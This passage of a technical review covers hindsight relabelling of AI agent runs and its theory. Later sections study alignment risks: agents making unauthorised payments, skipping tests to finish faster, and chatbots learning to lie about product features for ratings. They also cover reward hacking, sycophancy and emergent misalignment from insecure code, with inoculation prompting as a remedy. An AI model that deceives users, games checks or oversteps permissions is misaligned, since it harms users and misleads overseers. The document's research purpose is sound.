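Li and colleagues trained the small model Llama-3.2-1B on three text-based benchmarks. The tasks are household chores of up to 40 steps in ALFWorld, Minecraft crafting of up to 30 steps in PlanCraft, and purchases of up to 10 steps in WebShop. The table gives success rates in per cent for ALFWorld and PlanCraft, and scores out of 100 for WebShop purchases. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages over three training runs.

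| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| SFT with HSL | 93.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| DPO with HSL | 92.9 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| Training on the agent's own successes | 69.1 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 62.8 |
| SFT with extra demonstrations by the 70B model | 80.7 | 79.9 | 64.4 | 61.7 |

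HSL helped most on ALFWorld, where one run can reach several goals, and least on WebShop, where every run ends with a single purchase. Extra demonstrations by the 70B model helped much less than HSL did, so HSL's gains do not come simply from access to a stronger model. HSL also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. In new rooms, SFT with HSL succeeded 83.6% of the time with 800 demonstrations, while SFT alone reached 78.4% with more than 3,200.

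Masking mattered most when demonstrations were scarce. Without it, the score fell from 83.6% to 58.2%, close to the 55.2% for SFT alone. Another version relabelled only failed runs, and only with the last goal reached, as earlier methods do. With all the demonstrations, it scored 70.2% in new rooms, worse than SFT alone. A well-trained agent fails less often, which leaves fewer runs to relabel. Much of HSL's benefit must therefore come from goals reached along the way, including those in successful runs.

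### AgentHER, stage by stage

HSL's reviewer chooses from a fixed list of goal types, which most real settings lack. AgentHER lets a model write any request that fits the run, and so needs stricter checks:

1. **Failure analysis.** A classifier labels the type of failure and rates its severity. The pipeline drops runs with invented observations, contradictory reasoning or catastrophic misuse of a tool. It keeps runs with lesser faults, such as a broken constraint or an unfinished task.
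2. **Outcome summary.** GPT-4o mini lists what the agent found and did, using only facts that appear in the observations.
3. **New prompt and verification.** GPT-4o mini writes a request that would make the run a perfect success and gives it a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold of 0.5, a separate model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the request with the trajectory. Its prompt tells it to reject any claim that the trajectory does not clearly support. It must also reach 0.5, and GPT-4o mini has up to three tries.
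4. **Packaging.** A script turns each accepted pair into training data for SFT and DPO.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful WebArena runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 5,000 failed and 2,000 successful runs from ToolBench, which tests the use of online services. The pipeline rejected 28.5% of the WebArena failures and 24.5% of the ToolBench ones. Three annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted WebArena labels valid, and 96.0% of a ToolBench sample. Without the second model, those figures were 94.1% and 92.3%. The annotators also considered more than a third of the labels that the confidence filter rejected to be valid.

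The table compares AgentHER with SFT on successful runs only. The WebArena figures are success rates on 200 tasks that played no part in training, and all figures are in per cent:

| Model | WebArena, successes only | WebArena, AgentHER | ToolBench, successes only | ToolBench, AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 29.9 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.9 | 37.7 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8 | 26.5 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
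| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 24.8 | 58.3 | 69.0 |

Part of the gain from relabelling failed runs does not depend on accurate labels. When Ding gave the failed runs random instructions, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 20.4% on WebArena, 2.6 points higher than when trained only on successful runs. But accurate labels account for more of the gain. Removing the confidence filter raised the share of wrong labels from 2.9% to 15.0% and cut the score from 26.5% to 22.3%.

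The DPO data also contributed 2.5 points, but their theoretical basis is weak. Each pair contains the same run twice, with the new request in the preferred version and the original request in the rejected one. Because the prompts differ, the β log Z terms do not cancel as they do in ordinary DPO, and the loss no longer compares two rewards. It works more like the contrastive loss in Hindsight Instruction Relabeling, tying a run to the instruction that fits it.

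### Checking a relabelled instruction

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a red jacket under $50, and the agent buys a blue one for $45. A reviewer could relabel the run in several ways:

| New instruction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a blue jacket for under $50. | Valid | The purchase meets both conditions. |
| Buy the cheapest blue jacket in the shop. | Invalid | The agent never compared the prices of all the blue jackets. |
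| Buy something. | Valid but useless | Any purchase would do, so the run teaches nothing about matching a colour or a price. |

AgentHER's verifier should reject the request for the cheapest jacket but would probably accept "Buy something", because it is prompted to check only whether the trajectory supports the request. GPT-4o mini is prompted for a request as complex as the original, but the verifier is not given the original and so cannot enforce this. *TreeCUA* (2026), a method for generating training data for computer-use agents, includes a more direct test. A model scores each run and its instruction from 0 to 3 on four criteria, including whether a real user might want the task, and the pipeline keeps only the pairs that score above a threshold.

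These checks depend on how well a model can judge a finished run. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators on 95 of 120 computer tasks, while hand-written checking programs agreed on 113. The judge had trouble when the screen did not show all the evidence. Judging one sub-task at a time may help. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* gives 94% agreement with human spot-checks for that approach, though on different tasks.

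If no request passes both models, AgentHER's published algorithm can fall back on one that GPT-4o mini scored between 0.4 and 0.5, without the verifier checking it.

One of Ding's examples shows how a mistake can pass both checks. A user wanted a list of a software project's open issues that had not been updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered for recent ones and got eight. It then reported eight open issues, none of them out of date, although the user presumably wanted the other three. AgentHER relabelled the run as a request for all open issues, and both models accepted it because the search had returned all 11. A model trained on this demonstration would learn to report only eight of the 11 issues it found.

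### Relabelling for reinforcement learning and for a knowledge base

In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use relabelled runs as a source of reward instead of as demonstrations. They train robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The robot makes eight attempts at each instruction. If the average success rate is below 0.8, the method picks one failed attempt and gives a vision-language model the video and a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes an instruction that describes what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot touched no object.

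The same model then scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for "unsure". GRPO trains on these scores and on the original task's rewards. If the new instruction fits none of the attempts, they receive little reward, whereas SFT would train on that instruction like any other. Removing the object list, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option reduced the gains.

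In simulation, the method needed about a fifth as many attempts as GRPO to reach the same success rate. On a physical robot arm that had to put a green container in a bowl, success rose from 0% to 56% over 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. The new instructions had to match the behaviour. When Xu and colleagues shuffled them among groups of attempts, success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%. They also adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling to one set of simulated tasks, where it succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for their own method.

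*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani et al., 2025) describes a method that doesn't change the model's weights. A model extracts lessons from an agent's runs and stores them as short documents, which the agent can look up during later tasks. When a run fails, another model writes a new task that fits what the agent did. The agent tests the new task by attempting it from scratch, and a grader marks the result. About half of these attempts succeed. HSL and AgentHER instead rely on a model's reading of the old run.

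Relabelling raised BREW's success rate from 56.8% to 61.7% on OSWorld's computer tasks, from 59.1% to 62.5% on customer service tasks, and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheets. The OSWorld gain came from relabelling only about ten failed runs. A developer can also read the stored documents and delete a bad lesson, which is much harder once training has changed a model's weights.

### What relabelling loses

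Relabelling a failed run can teach the model to repeat the run's detours. Suppose the shopping agent looked at two pairs of shoes before it bought the jacket. HSL would mask those steps if its reviewer noticed them. AgentHER keeps accepted runs unchanged, so the model learns that looking at shoes is part of buying a jacket, though AgentHER's failure analysis removes about three quarters of the WebArena runs in which the agent kept repeating one action. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) instead describes the whole route in the instruction. This suits directions through a building, but few shopping requests would include a detour.

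Easy goals can also outnumber hard ones in the relabelled data, because agents reach them by accident more often. In HSL's ALFWorld data, the most common goal was to put an object somewhere, while examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabelled set. After training with 800 original demonstrations, the agent succeeded at every task of the most common type but only 55% of the lamp tasks, even though training gave harder goals extra weight. Ding found that AgentHER's new requests covered 14 of 18 task types, compared with 11 for the original successes. But there were 2,144 new requests and only 500 successes, and a larger set would tend to cover more types anyway.

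Relabelling harms alignment most when the agent did something it wasn't allowed to do. Suppose the user had also said to ask before paying, and the agent paid with a saved card without asking. The new instruction "Buy a blue jacket for under $50 with my saved card" describes the run accurately, but it turns an unauthorised payment into something the user requested. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unsafe agent behaviour, covers such failures, where harmless requests lead to mistaken payments, unauthorised disclosures or destroyed data.

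AgentHER would probably accept this label. Its failure analysis treats a broken constraint as a minor fault, GPT-4o mini is not allowed to refer to the original request, and the verifier isn't given that request. The DPO data offer some protection because they mark the same run as the wrong response to the original request, but they can't help if the user never stated the boundary.

Li and colleagues warn that unintended goals may have little value or even be malicious. They suggest that a safeguard model could filter them but leave this to future work, and no published study seems to have tested the risk. The agent might learn to pay without asking only when the user tells it to, or it might pay without asking more often in general. In a mildly reassuring result from Xu and colleagues, a robot at first reached for a mug when told to close the microwave, and the method rewarded such attempts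 under instructions about the mug. By the end of training, the robot no longer went for the mug when told to close the microwave. But reaching for a mug is harmless, and the robot was also still earning rewards for the original task.

Two studies of agent data, neither of which used relabelled runs, suggest that filtering out harmful actions may not be enough to keep a model safe. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use, then tested whether it would leak information in a simulated scenario. The leak rate rose from 4.6% to about 24%, whether or not they had filtered out harmful actions. Records written to be harmless from the start still raised it to 15.5%. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that harmless-looking agent data can make models less safe.

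Editing the instruction can also make an agent more careful. In *SafeBranch* (2026), a critic adds a safety warning to a simulated robot's prompt, such as a reminder to turn off a fan before wiping it. The robot then acts safely. The method deletes the warning before training, so the robot learns to turn off the fan without a reminder.

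## What reward does relabelled data carry, and when does it mislead?

In relabelled data, the implicit reward for an answer depends on how likely the answer was to get its label. A model trained on answers labelled "good" or "bad", then asked for a good one, gives more probability to answers that raters tend to call good. It also still favours answers that are common in the training data, so it does not always choose the best one.

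The label misleads when the outcome depended on luck, when no answer in the data earned the label the user asks for, or when raters judged an answer before they knew its consequences.

### From Bayes' rule to a reward

Let μ(y | x) be the probability that the source of the data writes answer y to prompt x, and p(g | x, y) the probability that this answer gets the label g. The label can be a rating or an instruction that a reviewer writes for a finished run. A model that fits the labelled data perfectly learns p(y | x, g), the probability of each answer among those with label g. This distribution contains a reward:

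1. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x, g) = μ(y | x) × p(g | x, y) / p(g | x). Here p(g | x) is the share of all answers to x that get the label.
2. A positive number is the exponential of its logarithm, so the right-hand side equals μ(y | x) × exp(log p(g | x, y)) / p(g | x).
3. The best policy for the RLHF objective is π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z. The two formulas match if π_ref is μ, r is log p(g | x, y), β is 1 and Z is p(g | x).

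SFT on relabelled data therefore solves an RLHF problem without a reward model. The reward is 0 for an answer that always gets the label and minus infinity for one that never does. The KL penalty keeps the model's answers close to those of whoever wrote the data, but the developer can't choose its strength, which is fixed at β = 1. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) uses the same identity to train language agents on long tasks.

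### How far does one round move the model?

Suppose 10% of the answers in a dataset are careful. Raters label 90% of the careful answers and 30% of the rest "good". Out of 1,000 answers, 90 careful ones and 270 others get that label. Careful answers make up 90 / 360 = 25% of the good ones, so a model asked for a good answer gives a careful one 25% of the time, whereas a model that maximised the rating would always give a careful one.

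Repeating the process in rounds, as Quark does, moves the model further:

| Rounds of training | Careful answers | Answers rated good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 90% | 84% |

The odds of a careful answer triple in each round because 90% is three times 30%. After k rounds, the model is the best policy for the same reward with β = 1/k and the original source as the reference. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that such rounds converge on the best behaviour that the first policy could produce. Answers with zero probability under the first policy never appear.

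A developer can also strengthen the effect without retraining. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) does this for diffusion models by raising the conditioning term to a power at inference. In the example above, a power of 3 would give 75% careful answers, but it would also magnify any error in the learned term.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an exact formula for the gain. For a single choice, the success rate rises by a proportion equal to (standard deviation / mean)², calculated over the success rates of the available answers. In the example, the mean is 36% and the standard deviation is 18 points, so the success rate rises by a quarter, from 36% to 45%. If two answers succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and appear equally often in the data, one round raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. The model would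 need about 230 rounds to choose the better answer 99% of the time.

Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. A real model fits the data only approximately. For text, the resulting error in the success rate is at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the SFT loss on a whole answer minus its minimum. A Δ of 0.02 limits the error to 10 percentage points. An excess loss of 0.01 on each of 100 tokens gives a Δ of 1 and a limit of 71 points, which guarantees very little.

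Stopping short of the maximum reward preserves valid answers that a policy would drop if it only maximised reward, as in the earlier example of contractors who disagree. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that a language model should keep a varied distribution even when the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Conditioning keeps this variety, and two answers that raters like equally keep their relative frequencies.

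### Pooling answers to different instructions

The guarantee covers only a single standard of success. But relabelling often mixes answers that the model wrote for different instructions, which can make the model worse at following them.

Suppose a model always writes a short answer when asked to be brief and a long one when asked to be thorough. A reviewer who sees only the answer calls short answers "brief" two thirds of the time and "thorough" one third of the time, and does the reverse for long ones. If both requests are equally common, a third of the answers labelled "brief" are long. After training with the reviewer's labels in place of the original requests, the model writes a long answer to a third of the requests for a brief one. The reviewer now calls the answers to those requests "brief" 56% of the time, down from 67%.

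Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, describe relabelling as two steps. The first averages the model's behaviour over all instructions, and the second shifts that average towards each label. The second step always improves performance, but the first can reduce it by more than the second restores. In their example, performance fell by 13%. They also prove that repeated rounds can make a policy steadily worse, and more data or a larger network would not fix this.

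The averaging does no harm if the model was pursuing the same goal in every attempt. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling meets this condition because it asks the model for a correct answer every time it samples. The averaging is more likely to harm agent methods, since agents pursue many different goals in the same kitchen or on the same website. Hindsight Supervised Learning limits this harm by continuing to train on the original demonstrations.

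### Copying luck

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, while a gamble gives 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. A model trained on actions labelled with the rewards they produced will always gamble when asked for a reward of 10, because only the gamble produced that reward in the training data.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain that the model fails because selecting for a payoff of 10 removes every losing gamble, so gambling always works in the data it learns from. They prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if selecting for that outcome leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. An earlier tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), describes the same problem as optimism, because the policy is derived as if it could control events that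 it can't.

The choice of label determines how much harm luck does. The table assumes that the data contain the safe action and the gamble equally often:

| What the label records | What the user asks for | Safe action chosen | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | – | 50% | 3.00 |
| Exact payout | 10 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Whether the payout was at least 5 | Yes | 91% | 4.64 |
| "Success", with probability payout / 10 | Success | 83% | 4.33 |
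| Average payout of that action | 5 | 100% | 5.00 |

Russo uses the "success" label to make the guarantee apply to payouts of any size. A random draw marks a payout of 5 as a success half the time and a payout of 10 every time, so the chance of success is proportional to the average payout. A moderate threshold can do better, as it does here, but Russo shows that a threshold set too high favours actions with low average payouts and occasional large ones.

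ESPER, the method Paster and colleagues propose, uses the idea in the last row. It groups attempts so that a group's identity helps predict the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. It then labels every attempt with its group's average payout. In a gambling game where the safe action pays 1, ESPER averaged 1.0 and ordinary conditioning averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 out of 1 and ordinary conditioning scored 0.57. Ordinary conditioning did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with a twentieth as many. ESPER has to learn a model of the environment, which would be hard for an agent that deals with websites and people.

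Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, put a limit on the damage. If each step pays between 0 and 1, then

requested total − average total achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, α is the share of the data that achieved the requested total, and H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the limit is 1.2 for 10 steps, where the highest possible total is 10. For 100 steps it is 120, which is more than the highest possible total and so guarantees nothing.

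A later analysis, *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025), finds that performance changes continuously as a deterministic environment gains randomness, so a small enough amount does little harm. How small it must be depends on how rare the requested outcome is, because of the factor 1/α.

### Where does chance enter for a language model?

Text generation involves no luck of this kind, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. An answer that solved an equation once will therefore solve it again, and an exact checker will give it the same label each time.

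An agent's results depend partly on luck because tools and users can behave unpredictably. Suppose an agent always fixes a bug in 20 minutes if it tests its work. If it skips the tests, it takes four minutes, but the fix works only 60% of the time and takes the website down the other 40%. When a reviewer relabels the successful runs, the instruction "Fix the bug within five minutes" fits only those that skipped the tests. A model trained on those runs learns to skip testing when the user is in a hurry, and its training data contains no crashes under that instruction.

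Ratings of the same text vary by chance because raters often disagree, as InstructGPT's contractors did. Korbak and colleagues cite another study in which annotators agreed with the researchers only 63% of the time. Suppose everyone gives answer A a 4 out of 5, while answer B gets a 5 from 30% of raters and a 1 from the rest. A model asked for a 5 always produces B, even though B averages 2.2 and most raters dislike it, because nobody gives A a 5.

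Labelling each answer with its average rating would prevent this. Quark and ALT mostly avoid the problem because they take their labels from an automatic score, which is always the same for a given text. A simple "good" or "bad" label from one rater is also less risky, because over a large dataset the reward reflects the share of raters who approve, though not how strongly the others object.

### Asking for quality that the data lack

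If no answer in the data has label g, then p(g | x) is zero and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. The SFT loss doesn't constrain how the model responds when asked for g. The network may extrapolate sensibly from lower ratings, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

Very good answers can be missing even from large datasets. If a perfect answer needs ten independent parts and the model gets each one right half the time, only one answer in 1,024 is perfect. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with H steps in which a request leads to the better first action only if it asks for a total reward that at most one attempt in 10^(H/2) achieves. For 20 steps, that is one in 10 billion. Asking for a lower positive total makes the worse action more likely. The task has no randomness, so the failure comes entirely from learning from whole attempts.

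They also trained policies to steer a point towards a target surrounded by a penalty zone. The recorded attempts were random walks, which usually spent more time in the penalty zone than on the target. Policies conditioned on a high score never achieved a positive one. The policies did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the target.

Conditioning on whole attempts also doesn't reliably combine the good parts of different ones. Suppose one shopping run finds the right jacket but enters the wrong address, and another finds the wrong jacket but enters the right address. Neither run produces a correct order. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate the value of each intermediate state can join the two good halves, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning can fail to do so even with unlimited data. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) addresses luck by conditioning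 only on what the agent controls, but it doesn't solve this problem. Relabelling each half with its own instruction gives the model examples of both skills, but whether the model can combine them depends on how well it generalises.

### Ratings given before the consequences are known

Chain of Hindsight and similar methods use labels from people who have just read the answer but haven't yet acted on it. Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and none of the available models is 8K. If a false assurance that one is 8K pleases 95% of customers and the truth pleases 50%, asking the model for a pleasing answer multiplies the odds of the false assurance by 1.9. If customers gave their ratings after the television arrived, and only 5% of the deceived ones were still pleased while the truth still pleased 50%, the same request would divide the original odds by ten.

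*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether collecting ratings later helps. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses PPO or DPO and does not relabel instructions, but the same flaw in the ratings would also affect conditional fine-tuning. A chatbot advised simulated customers on three products, each with a price and eight features. Only the chatbot could see the features. Each customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, asked questions and then bought one product or none.

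One version of the training data used comparisons that the customer made straight after the conversation. In the other, a model first simulated the outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement, and the customer then judged the service. The researchers measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B after PPO:

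| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet satisfaction was almost at its maximum. DPO produced the same pattern, with a utility of −0.51 after immediate feedback and 0.18 after simulated outcomes.

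Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to play the customer, with chatbots based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for conditional fine-tuning. Ratings collected at the end of the conversation barely distinguished the two chatbots, so labels based on them would carry almost no information about which one had served its customers better.

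The effect also appeared outside shopping. On HaluEval's question-answering test, in which a model must spot invented information, accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training on simulated outcomes.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate, but it must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. If the simulator relied on the chatbot's false claim about 8K resolution, it would report a happy customer and reward the lie. In this experiment, the simulator could look up every feature in a table. Medical or financial advice has no such table, and its effects may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not capture such long chains of events.

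The shopping task also made deception unusually easy, because customers had no other way to check a product. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not use their second rating to penalise a chatbot that had talked them out of a suitable purchase.

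## Can a changed instruction alter what a model learns from bad answers?

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code that nobody asked for can make it misbehave on questions unrelated to code. The same code causes much less of this misbehaviour if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Researchers now deliberately add such requests to training data, a method called inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used to train Claude models. It makes the bad behaviour rarer under ordinary prompts, but a prompt that resembles the training data can bring it back.

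### The same code with a different request

A demonstration can fit more than one aim. Code with a security hole could come from a programmer who wants to harm the user, or from a teacher preparing an exercise. The request helps to distinguish these aims, so changing the request can change the reward the answer implies.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning. On other subjects, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of open questions 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked a coding context. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest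 in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It can be much weaker in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained Olmo-32B on insecure code, and its misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points.

The original study also had two control datasets:

| Dataset | Request | Answer | Broad misalignment? |
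|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | An ordinary coding task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | An ordinary coding task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class | The same insecure code | No |

The insecure and educational datasets contain the same answers, so the requests must account for the difference in what models learn from them. Betley and colleagues suggested that the educational requests give a reason for the insecure code that doesn't involve bad intentions.

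A later test weakened the result for the educational data. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on it and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. So in GPT-4.1, the educational requests had confined some of the misalignment to class-like prompts instead of preventing it. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

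### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting turns the educational control into a training method for data that teach something useful but also show an unwanted behaviour. The developer adds an instruction that asks for that behaviour, runs SFT with the answers unchanged, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling also pairs wrong answers with requests for wrong answers, but it requires checking every answer, while inoculation prompting can use one instruction for a whole dataset.

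The instruction has to name the bad behaviour. In the earlier example of an agent that paid without permission, the relabelled request to buy a jacket with a saved card makes the payment look ordinary. An inoculation prompt would instead tell the agent to pay without asking first. In theory, the agent would then learn to do this only when told to, and few users make that request.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary SFT taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. It used capitals less reliably than after ordinary SFT, so the instruction had also weakened a habit it didn't mention.

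The team then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded), and unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. Training with the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" removed nearly all of the broad misalignment in each case. When tested without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had learned, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues think this may be because the instruction described malice and not the narrow behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar result for three models with 6.9 billion parameters, where a strong instruction cut misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

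Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper that shares its main title with Tan and colleagues' work, tested whether a model can learn a useful skill from flawed training data without learning the flaw. The table compares the more successful instructions with ordinary SFT on the same data:

| Flaw learned from the training data | Model | Flaw under ordinary prompts | Wanted skill | Flaw when requested |
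|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B | Less common | More correct programs | No clear change |
| High ratings for any restaurant review that mentions ambience | Llama 3 8B | Weaker | More accurate ratings | Stronger |
| Agreeing with the user's maths even when it is wrong (in the training data, the user is always right) | Gemma 2B | Less common | Slightly worse on the trained task | No clear change |
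| Hostile replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B | Less common | Slightly more persuasive | Less common |

Every training answer in the coding experiment was a hack, yet with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems after training than before. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned code syntax and how to follow instructions from the hacked answers.

The last column matters because a model that has practised obeying bad requests might obey more of them. This happened in two of the six models the team tested, the Llama model in the table and Qwen 2.5 7B. The Qwen model hacked tests more often when asked to and complied with more harmful requests on a separate benchmark. The researchers suggest adding examples of refusals to the training data, but they did not test this.

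Small changes in wording also affect the results. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. On a rebuilt version of the same maths task, *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake. The model needs to give the right answer on this task as well as agree less often.

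### Why would asking for bad behaviour make it rarer?

Tan and colleagues argue that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. This is consistent with how SFT works, since it pulls a token's logit upwards with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If an instruction raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.88 before training starts, the initial pull falls from 0.98 to 0.12.

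A toy model with invented numbers shows the consequence. Let b be the logit of a bad answer under an ordinary prompt, which represents the model's general tendency to give that answer. Let c be the effect of some added text, so the logit is b + c when the text is present. The probability of the bad answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). b starts at −4, and training continues until the bad answer has a 98% probability under the training prompt. When every training example includes the text, b and c have the same gradient, so they rise by equal amounts.

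| Text added in training | c before training | Bad answers before training, with the text | Bad answers after training, with the text | Bad answers after training, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 98% |
| Irrelevant text | 0 | 1.8% | 98% | 49% |
| A request for the bad answer | 6 | 88% | 98% | 4.5% |

b has to rise by only 0.9 with the request, compared with 7.9 without any added text. After training, the model still gives the bad answer 98% of the time when the request is present, so it has not forgotten the behaviour.

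Several experiments support this account:

- Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training. Stronger instructions tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model didn't follow any of the instructions, so the comparison was impossible.
- Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob". That sentence then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. A matching sentence for capital letters had a weaker effect.
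- Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they trained to produce the bad behaviour and removed after the main training. The adapter lowered the loss at the start of that training, as the explanation predicts.

The adapters also worked where prompts failed, such as on hate speech that the model refused to write and on a cipher it had not yet learned. In both cases, an instruction could not make the bad answer likely before training. An adapter gives the model no reason to think the behaviour is acceptable, so inoculation does not seem to need a prompt that justifies the behaviour.

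The main rival explanation, which corresponds to the irrelevant text in the toy model, is that any fixed text in the training prompts can tie what a model learns to that text. Removing the text then weakens the behaviour, whatever the text meant. Riché and Warncke (2026) make this point in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They examined seven setups but could not say how much of the benefit comes from this effect, because the share varied so much between setups.

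This effect could also explain the loss of wanted habits, such as the weaker use of capitals in Tan and colleagues' Spanish experiment. An inoculation prompt is irrelevant to a wanted habit, so in the toy model the habit would appear only 49% of the time without the prompt. Varying the instruction's wording can restore wanted traits, but according to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, it often weakens the suppression of unwanted ones.

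The effect depends at least partly on the instruction's content. In Tan and colleagues' insecure-code experiment, an instruction that described subtle errors in code prevented broad misalignment, while a very similar one that didn't mention the errors failed to. In the experiments on 6.9-billion-parameter models, instructions describing the bad behaviour also did better than placebos.

Three papers offer explanations for why insecure code affects a model's general character at all. Soligo (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, reports that general misalignment gives a lower loss than misbehaving only in the narrow task, and is more robust to disturbance. Training would therefore tend to find the general solution first. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trace the effect to internal features that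 represent a misaligned persona. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes it to the erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion alone does not explain why the same code did less damage when paired with an educational request.

### Which prompts bring the behaviour back?

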